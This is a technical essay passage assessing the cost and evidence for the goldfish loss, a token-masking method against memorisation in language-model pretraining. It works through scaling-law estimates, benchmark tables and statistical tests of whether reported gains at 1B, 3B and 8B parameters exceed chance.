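To reach the same number of supervised tokens as a standard model, a goldfish model needs $k/(k-1)$ times as much input. Compute rises by about the same factor, because masking a token saves almost no work. The model still has to read the token and learn to use it when predicting later ones. The table below applies this factor to the 1.1B experiment, assuming the team's 1,280 GPU-hours covered 20 billion input tokens. It includes $k=50$ for comparison, although the team didn't train a model at that value.

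| k | Supervised tokens in 20 billion input tokens | Input needed for 20 billion supervised tokens | Extra input | Extra GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.3 billion | 30.0 billion | 50% | 640 |
| 4 | 15.0 billion | 26.7 billion | 33% | 427 |
| 8 | 17.5 billion | 22.9 billion | 14% | 183 |
| 32 | 19.4 billion | 20.6 billion | 3.2% | 41 |
| 50 | 19.6 billion | 20.4 billion | 2.0% | 26 |
| 128 | 19.8 billion | 20.2 billion | 0.8% | 10 |

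At $k=4$, a large developer's run with 10 trillion supervised tokens would need 3.3 trillion more input tokens and a third more computing, which would be a considerable extra expense. At $k=50$, it would need about 200 billion more input tokens.

A developer who has run out of new text could train the model twice on some of the existing text. That would restore the number of supervised tokens, but a hashed mask hides the same tokens both times. The model would train again on the same supervised tokens and never on the hidden ones. The experiment at equal supervised tokens used fresh text, so it doesn't show that repeated text would work as well.

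### What a scaling law predicts

A developer who cannot add text wants to know how much worse the model will be at equal input tokens. Hans and colleagues give no figure, but we can estimate one from a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's final loss to its size and the amount of training text. The best-known formula comes from the DeepMind team that trained the Chinchilla model in 2022:

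$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants the team fitted to more than 400 training runs.

Suppose that a masked token is worth nothing, as if someone had removed it from the training data. $D$ then shrinks to $(1-1/k)D$, and the terms for $E$ and model size cancel when we subtract one loss from the other. The expected increase is

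$$\Delta L = \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\left[\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)^{-\beta}-1\right]$$

With the constants published in 2022, $B=410.7$ and $\beta=0.28$, the data term is 0.536 for 20 billion tokens and 0.581 for 15 billion. The expected cost of $k=4$ is the difference, 0.045 nats per token. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural ones, as they are throughout here.)

But those constants contain errors. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the results of 240 of the runs from a published chart and refitted the formula. They found that the original team had rounded $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28, which noticeably biases the predictions. The original fitting procedure had also stopped before it reached the best values. The table compares the estimates from the three sets of constants, for $k=4$ in the 1.1B experiment and for $k=50$ with 83 billion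 input tokens.

| Constants | B | β | Expected increase, k = 4, 20 billion tokens | Expected increase, k = 50, 83 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, as published | 410.7 | 0.28 | 0.045 | 0.0020 |
| 2022, unrounded | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 0.041 | 0.0018 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 | 0.039 | 0.0016 |

The estimates are close even though the values of $B$ are not. A higher $B$ raises the data term and a higher $\beta$ lowers it, so quite different pairs of $B$ and $\beta$ can give nearly the same curve. All three estimates imply that perplexity would be 4 to 5% higher for $k=4$, for example 10.4 or 10.5 instead of 10, and about 0.2% higher for $k=50$.

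All three sets of constants describe the same group of training runs, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) argues that the formula itself often fits much worse than other methods and lacks theoretical support, but the formula remains common. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the Chinchilla approach as widely used, and *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) uses the 2022 constants and those of Besiroglu and colleagues as its two reference sets.

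The objections matter less for this estimate than they would for a forecast about much larger models. The original runs used 5 to 500 billion tokens and models of 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, so both cases in the table are within the range of the data. The estimate for $k=4$ only requires the slope of the curve between 15 and 20 billion tokens, and any formula that fitted the runs well would give a similar slope. A bigger source of error is that the Chinchilla runs used different text and a different tokeniser, which affect the loss per token.

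The weakest assumption is that masked tokens contribute nothing to training. The model still reads them as context, which helps it learn to predict the words that follow. Its 15 billion supervised tokens are also spread over 20 billion tokens of text, so they cover more documents than 15 billion consecutive tokens would. Masking could therefore reduce performance less than estimated. But a hashed mask excludes the same continuation from the loss whenever a sequence recurs, which may do more harm than removing text at random. With $h=13$, this should be rare outside copied passages.

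The experiment at equal supervised tokens provides a rough check. A goldfish model with 20 billion supervised tokens processes 6.7 billion more tokens than a standard model trained on 20 billion, so it should reach a lower final loss if masked tokens help as context, and the same loss if they contribute nothing. Hans and colleagues found the two losses nearly equal. Masked tokens therefore seem to add little, and about 0.04 nats is a reasonable estimate for $k=4$, although a difference of 0.01 between the final losses could easily go unnoticed on their chart.

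A perplexity gap of that size is compatible with the flat benchmark scores. We would expect the same gap between two standard models trained on 15 and 20 billion tokens, and it could easily fail to show up on six tests where small models score not far above chance. For $k=50$, the value Xu and colleagues used in their 83-billion-token runs, the expected gap is more than twenty times smaller. If their goldfish and standard models differ in perplexity by much more than 0.2%, the 2% of missing training signal is unlikely to be the reason.

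## What happens at 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters?

Xu and colleagues trained a standard model and a goldfish model at each of three sizes and published exact scores, which makes theirs the most informative small-scale comparison. At 1B, the goldfish model was slightly worse in both perplexity and average accuracy. At 3B, its perplexity was better but its average accuracy was slightly worse. At 8B, it did better on almost every test. The team concluded that the goldfish loss becomes more beneficial as models grow. That conclusion rests on one pair of runs per size, and there are good reasons to doubt it, but the scores make a large drop in capability unlikely at these sizes.

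### The six models

All six models use the Llama architecture and started from random parameters. Each trained on the 83-billion-token mix described earlier, in which books made up 2% of the text, or about 1.7 billion tokens including repeats.

The goldfish models used a hashed mask with $k=50$ and $h=50$, which removed about 2% of tokens from the loss and left about 82 billion supervised tokens. Both models in each pair processed the same number of input tokens. The scaling law used above predicts that the mask increases perplexity by about 0.2%. The predicted increase is the same at every model size because the formula's data term doesn't depend on the number of parameters.

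Xu and colleagues used a random seed of 42 in all their experiments. The seed determines a model's initial parameters and, usually, the order of its training data. Each score below comes from a single trained model.

### The scores

The perplexities are for WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The other figures are accuracies in per cent, and "normalised" means length-normalised.

| Test | 1B standard | 1B goldfish | 3B standard | 3B goldfish | 8B standard | 8B goldfish |
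|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText perplexity (lower is better) | 18.71 | 18.96 | 15.42 | 15.01 | 13.15 | 12.44 |
| HellaSwag | 40.43 | 40.44 | 46.13 | 46.01 | 49.74 | 50.29 |
| HellaSwag, normalised | 52.31 | 52.41 | 59.93 | 59.89 | 65.74 | 66.61 |
| ARC-Challenge | 33.36 | 32.08 | 38.40 | 36.52 | 42.24 | 43.00 |
| ARC-Challenge, normalised | 35.15 | 32.25 | 40.44 | 40.10 | 45.99 | 46.67 |
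| ARC-Easy | 68.10 | 67.68 | 73.65 | 71.84 | 75.97 | 76.89 |
| ARC-Easy, normalised | 63.13 | 63.38 | 68.01 | 67.76 | 72.18 | 73.78 |
| PIQA | 71.00 | 71.11 | 73.99 | 73.72 | 75.52 | 75.63 |
| WinoGrande | 53.91 | 53.43 | 57.06 | 58.41 | 61.88 | 62.43 |
| CommonsenseQA | 21.79 | 19.00 | 21.87 | 20.72 | 20.56 | 20.39 |
| MMLU | 23.65 | 25.10 | 25.69 | 25.42 | 24.53 | 26.98 |

The goldfish model had the higher plain accuracy on three of the seven tests at 1B, one at 3B and six at 8B, for a total of 10 out of 21. These counts are based on the scores, not on the original table's bolding, which is meant to mark the better score in each pair. The table wrongly bolds the goldfish model's 53.43 for WinoGrande at 1B, where the standard model scored 53.91.

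Two of the tests, CommonsenseQA and MMLU, add little information because all six models scored close to chance: 19% to 22% on CommonsenseQA (chance is 20%) and 23% to 27% on MMLU (chance is 25%). Neither score rises reliably with model size, as it would if it reflected what the models had learned. This fits the finding by Gu and colleagues that a 7B model's score on MMLU with lettered answers stayed at chance for about 400 billion tokens of training, nearly five times as much text as these models were trained on.

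Yet these two tests produced the largest differences in plain accuracy at 1B and 8B. The 1B goldfish model was 2.79 points behind on CommonsenseQA, and the 8B goldfish model was 2.45 points ahead on MMLU. A model that can't use lettered options may favour one letter, and its score then depends on how often that letter is correct. The 8B goldfish model's lead on MMLU is therefore weak evidence of greater knowledge.

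The next table gives the average differences between the goldfish and standard models. A positive accuracy figure means the goldfish model did better. In the rows with normalised scores, only HellaSwag and both ARC sets are normalised, and the rest use plain accuracy.

| Goldfish minus standard | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | +1.3% | −2.7% | −5.4% |
| Mean accuracy, seven tests, plain | −0.49 | −0.59 | +0.74 |
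| Mean accuracy, seven tests, normalised where available | −0.61 | −0.14 | +0.87 |
| Mean accuracy without CommonsenseQA and MMLU, plain | −0.41 | −0.55 | +0.58 |
| Mean accuracy without CommonsenseQA and MMLU, normalised where available | −0.58 | +0.09 | +0.76 |

No average differs by as much as one point. The signs at 1B and 8B are the same in every row, but the result at 3B depends on the scoring method. On ARC-Easy, for example, the 3B goldfish model was 1.81 points behind in plain accuracy, which is 43 of the 2,376 questions. With length-normalised scoring, which changes only the rule for picking an answer, it was 0.25 points behind, or six questions. A real loss of scientific knowledge should have shown up clearly under both scoring methods.

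The 3B goldfish model predicted text better but answered fewer questions correctly. Such mismatches are common in small experiments. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared eight training configurations and found that the ranking by loss did not fully match the ranking by accuracy. It used loss as the main measure because individual benchmarks were too noisy to separate similar methods.

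 By that standard, the 3B result counts slightly in favour of the goldfish loss.

### Does the advantage grow with size?

Xu and colleagues describe the goldfish models as competitive on all benchmarks, with "this advantage becoming more pronounced as model scale increases". The best support for this claim is in perplexity, where the goldfish model is 1.3% worse at 1B, 2.7% better at 3B and 5.4% better at 8B.

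However, three points are very few for a trend. If the loss made no difference and all three comparisons were equally noisy, the six possible orders of the results would be equally likely, so a steady improvement with size would appear by chance one time in six. The trend appears in normalised scores but not in plain accuracy, where the average is lower at 3B than at 1B.

The six wins out of seven at 8B are not six independent pieces of evidence, because they all come from the same two models. If one training run happens to go well, its model will tend to do better on many tests, and on perplexity too.

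The models also differ in more than size:

| | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens per parameter | About 70 | About 26 | About 10 |
| Warm-up, in updates | 2,000 | 2,000 | 200 |
| Highest learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.00022 |
| Weight decay | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| GPU-hours per model | About 600 | About 1,440 | About 3,060 |

Warm-up is the opening phase of training, when the learning rate rises to its peak. Weight decay shrinks the parameters slightly at every update, which discourages a model from fitting its data too closely. Both models in a pair presumably had the same settings, so these differences don't bias the comparison at any one size. But they make it impossible to attribute a change between 3B and 8B to size alone. Ten times as much weight decay could plausibly change how a model memorises, and therefore how a loss that suppresses memorisation affects it.

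The 1B and 3B results are easier to compare because the training settings in the table are the same for both. From 1B to 3B, perplexity shifted in the goldfish model's favour, while plain accuracy shifted slightly against it.

The number of training tokens per parameter changes between 1B and 3B, and again between 3B and 8B. The Chinchilla results are often summarised as a rule that about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing. By that rule, the 1B models were trained on far more text than necessary, the 3B models on about the right amount, and the 8B models on half the right amount. An apparent effect of size could therefore be an effect of short training. To match the 1B models' ratio, an 8B model would need about 560 billion tokens, which would take roughly 20,000 GPU-hours at the team's training speed.

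### Could suppression free up capacity?

One explanation for the 8B result is that memorising books uses up part of a model's capacity. If the goldfish loss prevents this, the model can use that capacity to learn more general skills. The benefit should then grow with size, because larger models memorise more.

We can estimate how much capacity the books would have to occupy. A fall in perplexity from 13.15 to 12.44 is a fall in loss of about 0.056 nats. In the Chinchilla formula, the term for model size is $A/N^{\alpha}$, with published constants of $A=406.4$ and $\alpha=0.34$. For 8 billion parameters, this term is about 0.174. If the standard model's extra loss came from having fewer parameters available, its effective size $N_{\text{eff}}$ would satisfy

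$$\frac{406.4}{N_{\text{eff}}^{0.34}} = 0.174 + 0.056$$

which gives about 3.5 billion parameters. If the perplexities are per word instead of per token, the gap per token is about a quarter smaller, and the answer is about 4.3 billion. Either way, the repeated books would have to take up roughly half of the standard model.

That is a lot for 2% of the training text, though repeated data can do disproportionate damage. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2022 that repeating 0.1% of a dataset 100 times made an 800-million-parameter model perform only as well as a 400-million-parameter one. But the repeated text in that experiment made up about 10% of all training tokens, five times the share of books here.

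A more serious problem is that a sparse mask hardly reduces what a model can store. With $k=50$, a sequence of 8,192 tokens contains about 164 masked tokens, and the model trains on the other 8,000 or so at every exposure. Because masked tokens stay in the context, the model can still learn the tokens that follow them. It could fail to reproduce the passage and still have stored 98% of it, which would free very little capacity.

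In another experiment, Xu and colleagues replaced the opening of each repeated book sequence with unrelated text, so that the repeated part always began deep inside the sequence. The resulting 8B model could not recite the books, but its perplexity on them still fell from 82 after one exposure to less than 4 after 128, so it had evidently stored a lot about them. The model's average accuracy on the seven benchmarks was within 0.1 points of the standard model's, and its WikiText perplexity was worse, at 15.71, so preventing recall doesn't automatically improve an 8B model.

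### Could the difference be luck?

Two models that differ only in their random seed have slightly different losses and scores. The size of this variation determines how much we can conclude from comparing a single pair of models.

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports that random initialisation or data order changes accuracy on individual benchmarks by 2 to 4 percentage points for models of 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, which is close to the conditions of the 1B comparison. No accuracy difference between the paired models above exceeds 2.9 points, so this randomness could account for any one of them.

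Averages over several tests vary less between runs than scores on a single test. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) includes three runs of a baseline with different seeds, which averaged 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5%. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), three versions of a 1.6B model averaged 55.7%, 55.5% and 55.6%, even though their CommonsenseQA scores differed by up to 1.7 points. These three versions shared the first 90% of their training, so their results understate the variation between separate runs.

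The 8B goldfish model's average gain of 0.74 points is a little larger than either of those ranges, but about half of it comes from MMLU, where the models were near chance. At 1B and 3B, the goldfish models' averages are lower by similar amounts. If seed variation were too small to explain the gain at 8B, it would also be too small to explain the drops at 1B and 3B, and the goldfish loss would have to hurt small models and help large ones. Noise of about half a point in each comparison would explain all three differences more simply.

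The perplexity gaps are harder to explain by seed variation. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation in final loss of 0.0082 nats across five runs of a 300-million-parameter model trained on 200 million tokens, so two runs would typically differ by about 0.012 nats. The gap between Xu's models was about 0.013 nats at 1B, 0.027 at 3B and 0.056 at 8B. Seed variation could easily produce the 1B gap, but the 8B gap is nearly five times the typical difference between two runs, or three and a half times if the perplexities are per word.

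Those small models are only a rough guide, and WikiText perplexity may be less stable than loss on text similar to the training data. When Xu and colleagues stopped another 1B model from attending to the marker at the start of each document, its WikiText perplexity fell from 18.71 to 17.89, or 4.4%, although the model still memorised passages and its average accuracy dropped slightly. Doubling the batch size left perplexity almost unchanged at 18.75, but tripling it raised perplexity to 20.74. These changes were deliberate, so they don't measure seed variation, but they show that WikiText perplexity can shift by several per cent without a matching change in recall or accuracy.

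The size of the 8B gap is itself a reason for suspicion. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, the technical report on Apertus, describe a 3B model in which they changed the optimiser, activation function, normalisation and learning-rate schedule and added the goldfish loss. The whole package lowered the final training loss by 0.063 nats, from 1.906 to 1.843. It would be remarkable if masking 2% of tokens achieved nearly as much by itself. (Because the team made all the changes together, their result can't show what the goldfish loss contributed.)

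### What does sharing a seed guarantee?

Luck can still affect the comparison, even though both models used seed 42. If the software used the seed in the same way in both runs, the models started with the same parameters and read the same text in the same order. But the mask changes the loss at almost every update, so their parameters begin to diverge immediately.

In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) studied such divergence in GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters. They trained pairs that were identical for the first 199 updates, then replaced one of the 256 text sequences in a single batch. By the end of training, the distance between the paired models' parameters had reached 44% of the distance between models with different seeds. But changing the content of the inserted passage made no detectable difference to loss on held-out text; the average difference across eight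 seeds was 0.0004 nats.

This suggests that a shared seed can keep two models closely matched in performance even as their parameters diverge. However, a goldfish run differs from a standard run throughout training, not in just one sequence. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, fixing part of the randomness reduced the variation in loss very little. The standard deviation was still 0.0072 nats when the models had the same initial parameters and only the data order varied, and 0.0076 when only the initial parameters varied. A shared seed may therefore remove some of the random variation from Xu's comparison, but one pair of runs can't show how much.

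### Which explanation is more likely?

Freed capacity would explain the direction of the perplexity trend, but the mask seems too sparse to free much. Chance would explain the mixed accuracy scores and the small gaps at 1B, but it is unlikely to produce a perplexity gap as large as the one at 8B. Some of that gap could also come from an unintended difference between the two 8B runs, or from settings, possibly the short warm-up, that made training at that size more sensitive to small changes. Some combination of these seems more likely than a real benefit of the size observed, though the evidence doesn't rule one out.

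More training runs could help distinguish between the two explanations. If suppression frees capacity, the 8B goldfish model should outperform the standard model with nearly every seed, and its advantage should disappear when the training data contains no repeated books. A standard model trained without those books should also do about as well as the goldfish model. If the result was luck, which model scores higher should change from seed to seed, and gaps of similar size should appear even without repeated text.

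Another test would require no new training. The standard 8B model had a perplexity of 1.01 on passages it had seen 128 times. If the goldfish model used much less capacity on the same passages, its perplexity on their supervised tokens should be far higher. A value close to 1.01 would mean that it had stored them almost as thoroughly but could not recite them.

Training another pair of 8B models, one goldfish and one standard, would take about 6,100 GPU-hours, enough for five more pairs at 1B. The smaller models could not settle whether there is a benefit at 8B, but they would show how much the difference between a goldfish and a standard model varies by chance. Larger seed studies are also feasible. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) trained ten models with the Llama-2-7B architecture on 210 billion tokens each, changing only the seed that set their initial parameters.

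Xu and colleagues published their paper at NeurIPS 2025, and Xu completed a master's thesis on the same line of work in August of that year. The thesis abstract contrasts training on extremely repetitive data with training that includes the books only sparsely. Neither the thesis abstract nor the paper's abstract mentions repeated runs, so the claim that the benefit grows with size still depends on the six models above.

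## Are differences of one or two points evidence of anything?

Almost none of these differences is evidence of anything on its own. A benchmark score depends partly on which questions the test contains and partly on random variation in training. Together, these could produce nearly all the accuracy gaps that Xu and colleagues found between their goldfish and standard models. But errors of this size could also hide a real drop of a point or more, so the scores don't show that the goldfish loss doesn't reduce accuracy.

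### The error in one score

ARC-Challenge uses 1,172 questions to measure how well a model answers questions of that kind in general. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating a test's questions as a random sample from a much larger imaginary pool. A given model would get slightly more or fewer questions right on another sample of 1,172. The standard error measures how much the score typically varies between samples.

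Suppose a model would answer a share $p$ of the pool correctly. If we score each answer as 1 or 0, the score on one random question has a variance of $p(1-p)$. Averaging over $n$ independent questions divides the variance by $n$, so

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard 1B model scored 33.36% on ARC-Challenge, which gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3336\times 0.6664}{1172}} = 0.0138$$

or about 1.4 points. The goldfish model's standard error is nearly the same. When we subtract one score from another, the variances add:

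$$\text{SE}_{\text{difference}} = \sqrt{1.38^2+1.36^2} \approx 1.9 \text{ points}$$

On ARC-Challenge, the goldfish model was 1.28 points behind, or two thirds of a standard error. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens only 5% of the time when there is no real difference. The gap would have to be at least 3.8 points to be significant.

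The formula assumes independent questions. When several questions share a passage, the true standard error is larger. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on one reading test.

### The average over five tests

Averaging over several tests reduces the error. CommonsenseQA and MMLU need separate treatment because the models scored near chance on them. For the other five tests, the standard error of the average difference at 1B is

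$$\frac{1}{5}\sqrt{0.69^2+1.94^2+1.35^2+1.50^2+1.98^2} \approx 0.70 \text{ points}$$

The table gives differences in plain accuracy, calculated from the scores Xu and colleagues published. A positive figure means the goldfish model did better.

| Test | Standard error of the difference at 1B | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.69 | +0.01 | −0.12 | +0.55 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.94 | −1.28 | −1.88 | +0.76 |
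| ARC-Easy | 1.35 | −0.42 | −1.81 | +0.92 |
| PIQA | 1.50 | +0.11 | −0.27 | +0.11 |
| WinoGrande | 1.98 | −0.48 | +1.35 | +0.55 |
| Average of the five | 0.70 | −0.41 | −0.55 | +0.58 |

The standard errors at 3B and 8B are almost identical, so the average difference is within one standard error of zero at all three sizes. Measured in standard errors, the largest gap on any one benchmark is 1.4, on ARC-Easy at 3B.

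How large would a real effect have to be for this comparison to detect it? The observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors, and it varies around the true effect with the same standard error. It will pass the threshold 80% of the time if the true effect is another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. The smallest effect the comparison would usually detect is therefore

$$(1.96+0.84)\times 0.70 \approx 2.0 \text{ points}$$

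If the goldfish loss really lowered scores by one point, a comparison like this would show a significant difference only about 30% of the time. If it lowered them by half a point, the chance would be 11%.

Two points is a lot on these tests. The standard 3B model averaged only 4.5 points more than the standard 1B model. At that rate, a developer would need a model over 60% larger to make up a two-point loss.

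Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. We would need about 150,000 questions to detect a half-point difference 80% of the time on a single test where models score about 40%, as they did on HellaSwag at 1B.

### Comparing answers question by question

The calculation so far treats the two models as if they had answered different questions, but they answered the same ones, and models tend to get the same questions right. A paired analysis accounts for this by counting only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

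On ARC-Challenge at 1B, the standard model answered 391 questions correctly and the goldfish model 376, a difference of 15. Let $b$ be the number that only the standard model got right and $c$ the number that only the goldfish model got right. The standard error of the difference, counted in questions, is approximately $\sqrt{b+c}$. The published scores tell us that $b-c=15$, but not how large $b$ and $c$ are:

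| Only the standard model right | Only the goldfish model right | Standard error, in points | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 265 | 250 | 1.94 | 0.7 |
| 65 | 50 | 0.91 | 1.4 |
| 15 | 0 | 0.33 | 3.9 |

The first row is about what we would expect if the models' correct answers were unrelated. In the last row, the goldfish model would have lost 15 correct answers and gained none, which would be strong evidence of harm. All three rows fit the published scores, so a paired test needs the results for each question. Rerunning the tests on the six finished models and saving every answer would provide those results.

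Without those answers, we can only estimate how much pairing would help. If the two models' results on individual questions have correlation $\rho$, pairing multiplies the standard error by about $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on agreement, using models at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. Models that differed only in their seed agreed on answers at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

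The gaps in the table give a second estimate. If the models' results were uncorrelated and the loss had no effect, the 15 gaps would have a root mean square of about one standard error. Their actual root mean square is 0.6 standard errors. That fits a correlation of about 0.64, though 15 gaps are too few to determine it precisely.

With a correlation of 0.64, the standard error of the five-test average falls from 0.70 to about 0.42, and the comparison could usually detect an effect of 1.2 points. The average differences are then 1.0, 1.3 and 1.4 standard errors at 1B, 3B and 8B, so none is significant. The 8B gain would be significant only if the correlation were above 0.82. A correlation that high is possible for two good models trained on the same text, so the paired test is worth doing.

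### Scores near chance

On CommonsenseQA, the score from random guessing has a standard error of 1.1 points, and all six models scored within two standard errors of chance. Even the largest gap in plain accuracy at any size, the 1B goldfish model's deficit of 2.79 points, is not statistically significant.

MMLU results are easier to misread because the test is so large. With 14,042 questions, the standard error of the difference is only 0.52 points. The 8B goldfish model scored 26.98% and the standard model 24.53%, a gap of 4.7 standard errors, which chance in the choice of questions would almost never produce. The gap is statistically significant, but it may not reflect a difference in knowledge.

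The reason is that MMLU's correct answers are not spread evenly over the four letters. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) gives these shares:

| Correct letter | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 22.9% | 24.7% | 25.5% | 26.9% | – |
| CommonsenseQA | 19.6% | 20.8% | 19.8% | 20.6% | 19.2% |

A model that answered D to every MMLU question would score about 26.9%, almost exactly the 8B goldfish model's score, and one that always answered B would score about 24.7%, close to the standard model's 24.53%. A difference in which letter the two models tend to choose could therefore produce nearly all of the gap. All six models' MMLU scores lie within the range possible from always choosing one letter, give or take a tenth of a point.

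*Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) describes a compressed model that scored 22.97% on MMLU, which at first looked like a catastrophic failure. The model had answered A to 13,852 of the 14,042 questions. The project then scored the text of the answers instead of the letters.

The match between 26.98% and 26.9% doesn't prove that Xu's model did the same. A weak preference for D plus a little real knowledge could give the same score. Counting how often each model chose each letter would show whether letter preference was the cause. Scoring the answer text instead of the letter would be better still. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan and colleagues tested their ten 7B models both ways after 210 billion tokens of training. The models averaged 25.9% when scored on letters, barely above chance, and 37.5% when scored on answer text, so they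 had learned things that the lettered test did not detect.

### What would change if the models were retrained

A standard error based on questions describes how the scores of these two models would vary on other questions, but a developer wants to know how the goldfish loss affects models in general. If Xu and colleagues had trained both models again with a different seed, they would have obtained two different models, and testing the original pair on a million questions would not show how different the new ones were.

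*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares language models that route text through different specialised parts. Two models with the same design but different seeds differed in loss by 0.013 nats, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.005 to 0.021. The interval excludes zero, so retraining the same design with a new seed was enough to produce a statistically significant difference.

Single runs are nevertheless common. *SPICE* (2026), a paper on training language models across many machines, uses one seed per configuration because repeated runs are expensive, and it cites several recent pretraining papers that do the same. The best evidence on seed variation near 8B comes from Madaan and colleagues' ten 7B models, which differed only in their initial parameters. The table compares the variation among these models with the error from question sampling and with the gaps between Xu's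 8B models.

| Test | Standard error of one score from question sampling | Standard deviation across ten seeds | Typical difference between two runs | Goldfish minus standard at 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 1.40 | 0.80 | 1.13 | +0.76 |
| HellaSwag | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.30 | +0.55 |
| PIQA | 1.02 | 0.41 | 0.58 | +0.11 |
| MMLU with letters | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.81 | +2.45 |

The fourth column is the third multiplied by $\sqrt{2}$, because both models in a comparison vary. The ARC-Challenge and PIQA gaps are smaller than a change of seed would typically produce. The MMLU gap is about three times the typical difference, so the two 8B models probably behaved differently on that test. This could reflect a difference in knowledge or in preference for certain answer letters.

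The 8B goldfish model's lead on HellaSwag was nearly twice the typical difference in plain accuracy, and almost three times with length-normalised scoring (+0.87). The model also had much lower perplexity. In eight runs of a 1.3B model, Allen-Zhu found that HellaSwag and Wikipedia perplexity were relatively stable across seeds, while other benchmarks varied greatly. The goldfish model's leads on two of the most stable measures are therefore better evidence of a real difference between the two models than the number of tests it won.

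A real difference between two models can be an accident of training. Van der Wal and colleagues found that eight of their ten runs at 410 million parameters gave consistent results, while two had sudden jumps in loss and finished with clearly worse accuracy. They found no such outliers at the four smaller sizes. If the standard 8B run had a mild version of this problem, the goldfish model would look better on perplexity and most benchmarks even if the goldfish loss had no benefit. The training curves of both runs would show any large jump.

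Seed variation in loss also differs widely between setups. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.0027 nats across five runs of a 50-million-parameter model, about a third of the value used earlier from *Pre-training under infinite compute*. *SPICE* cites a value of up to 0.011 nats for 134-million-parameter models. The 1B perplexity gap of about 0.013 nats would be more than three times the typical difference between two runs under the lowest estimate, but unremarkable under the highest. The 8B gap of 0.056 nats is large under all three estimates, though they all come from much smaller models.

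Repeating a comparison with a few seeds shows which loss differences are reliable. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) compares a modified architecture with a standard one. At 191 million parameters, the modified model's loss differed by −0.0047, +0.0011 and −0.0064 nats in three paired runs, so which model had the lower loss depended on the seed. At 374 million parameters, the differences were −0.0227 and −0.0261 nats in two runs. A single seed at each size would not have shown that the result at the larger size was much more reliable.

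Researchers who can't train several models can estimate the noise from the saved versions of one. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained twenty 1B models, varying the initial parameters in ten and the data order in the other ten. The benchmarks whose scores varied most across these models also varied most between successive saved versions of a single model late in training. On ARC-Challenge, the scores of the last 30 saved versions of a 1B model spanned 1.7 points. Stopping the run slightly earlier or later could therefore have changed the score by more than the goldfish loss did at 1B.

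The same team reports that BoolQ scores have little error from question sampling but fluctuate widely during training. This is a reason for caution about the BoolQ gap that Hans's team found, which depended on a single control model.

Which error is larger depends on the setting. For Madaan's models, the error from question sampling was larger than the variation between training runs on most of the multiple-choice tests in the table. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which is about fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), the variation between training runs was about twice the sampling error.

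### A yardstick from the same experiments

Xu and colleagues trained other 1B models for reasons unrelated to the goldfish loss, and those models show how much scores can move after other changes. Hiding the start marker, for example, removes only one token from each sequence of 8,192, and there is no obvious reason it should affect knowledge of science. The table shows how each model's results differed from those of the same standard 1B model.

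| Change to the 1B model | Perplexity | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | PIQA | WinoGrande | Average of the five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish loss | +0.25 | +0.01 | −1.28 | −0.42 | +0.11 | −0.48 | −0.41 |
| Start marker hidden | −0.82 | +0.55 | −1.96 | −0.04 | +0.16 | +0.63 | −0.13 |
| Batch size doubled | +0.04 | −0.58 | −2.39 | −0.30 | −0.87 | +1.97 | −0.43 |
| Openings of repeated passages replaced | +3.60 | +0.70 | −1.53 | +0.63 | +0.93 | +1.10 | +0.37 |

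Hiding the marker changed perplexity more than three times as much as the goldfish loss did and lowered the ARC-Challenge score by two points. Xu and colleagues describe the resulting model as on par with the standard one. By that criterion, the 1B goldfish model is also on par, and a gain of less than a point at 8B is no reason to say that the goldfish loss improves a model.

The yardstick is imperfect because these were deliberate changes and some may have had real effects, which would make the variation in the table larger than the variation between seeds. Hiding the marker, for example, could affect performance because models often use the first tokens of a sequence as an anchor for attention.

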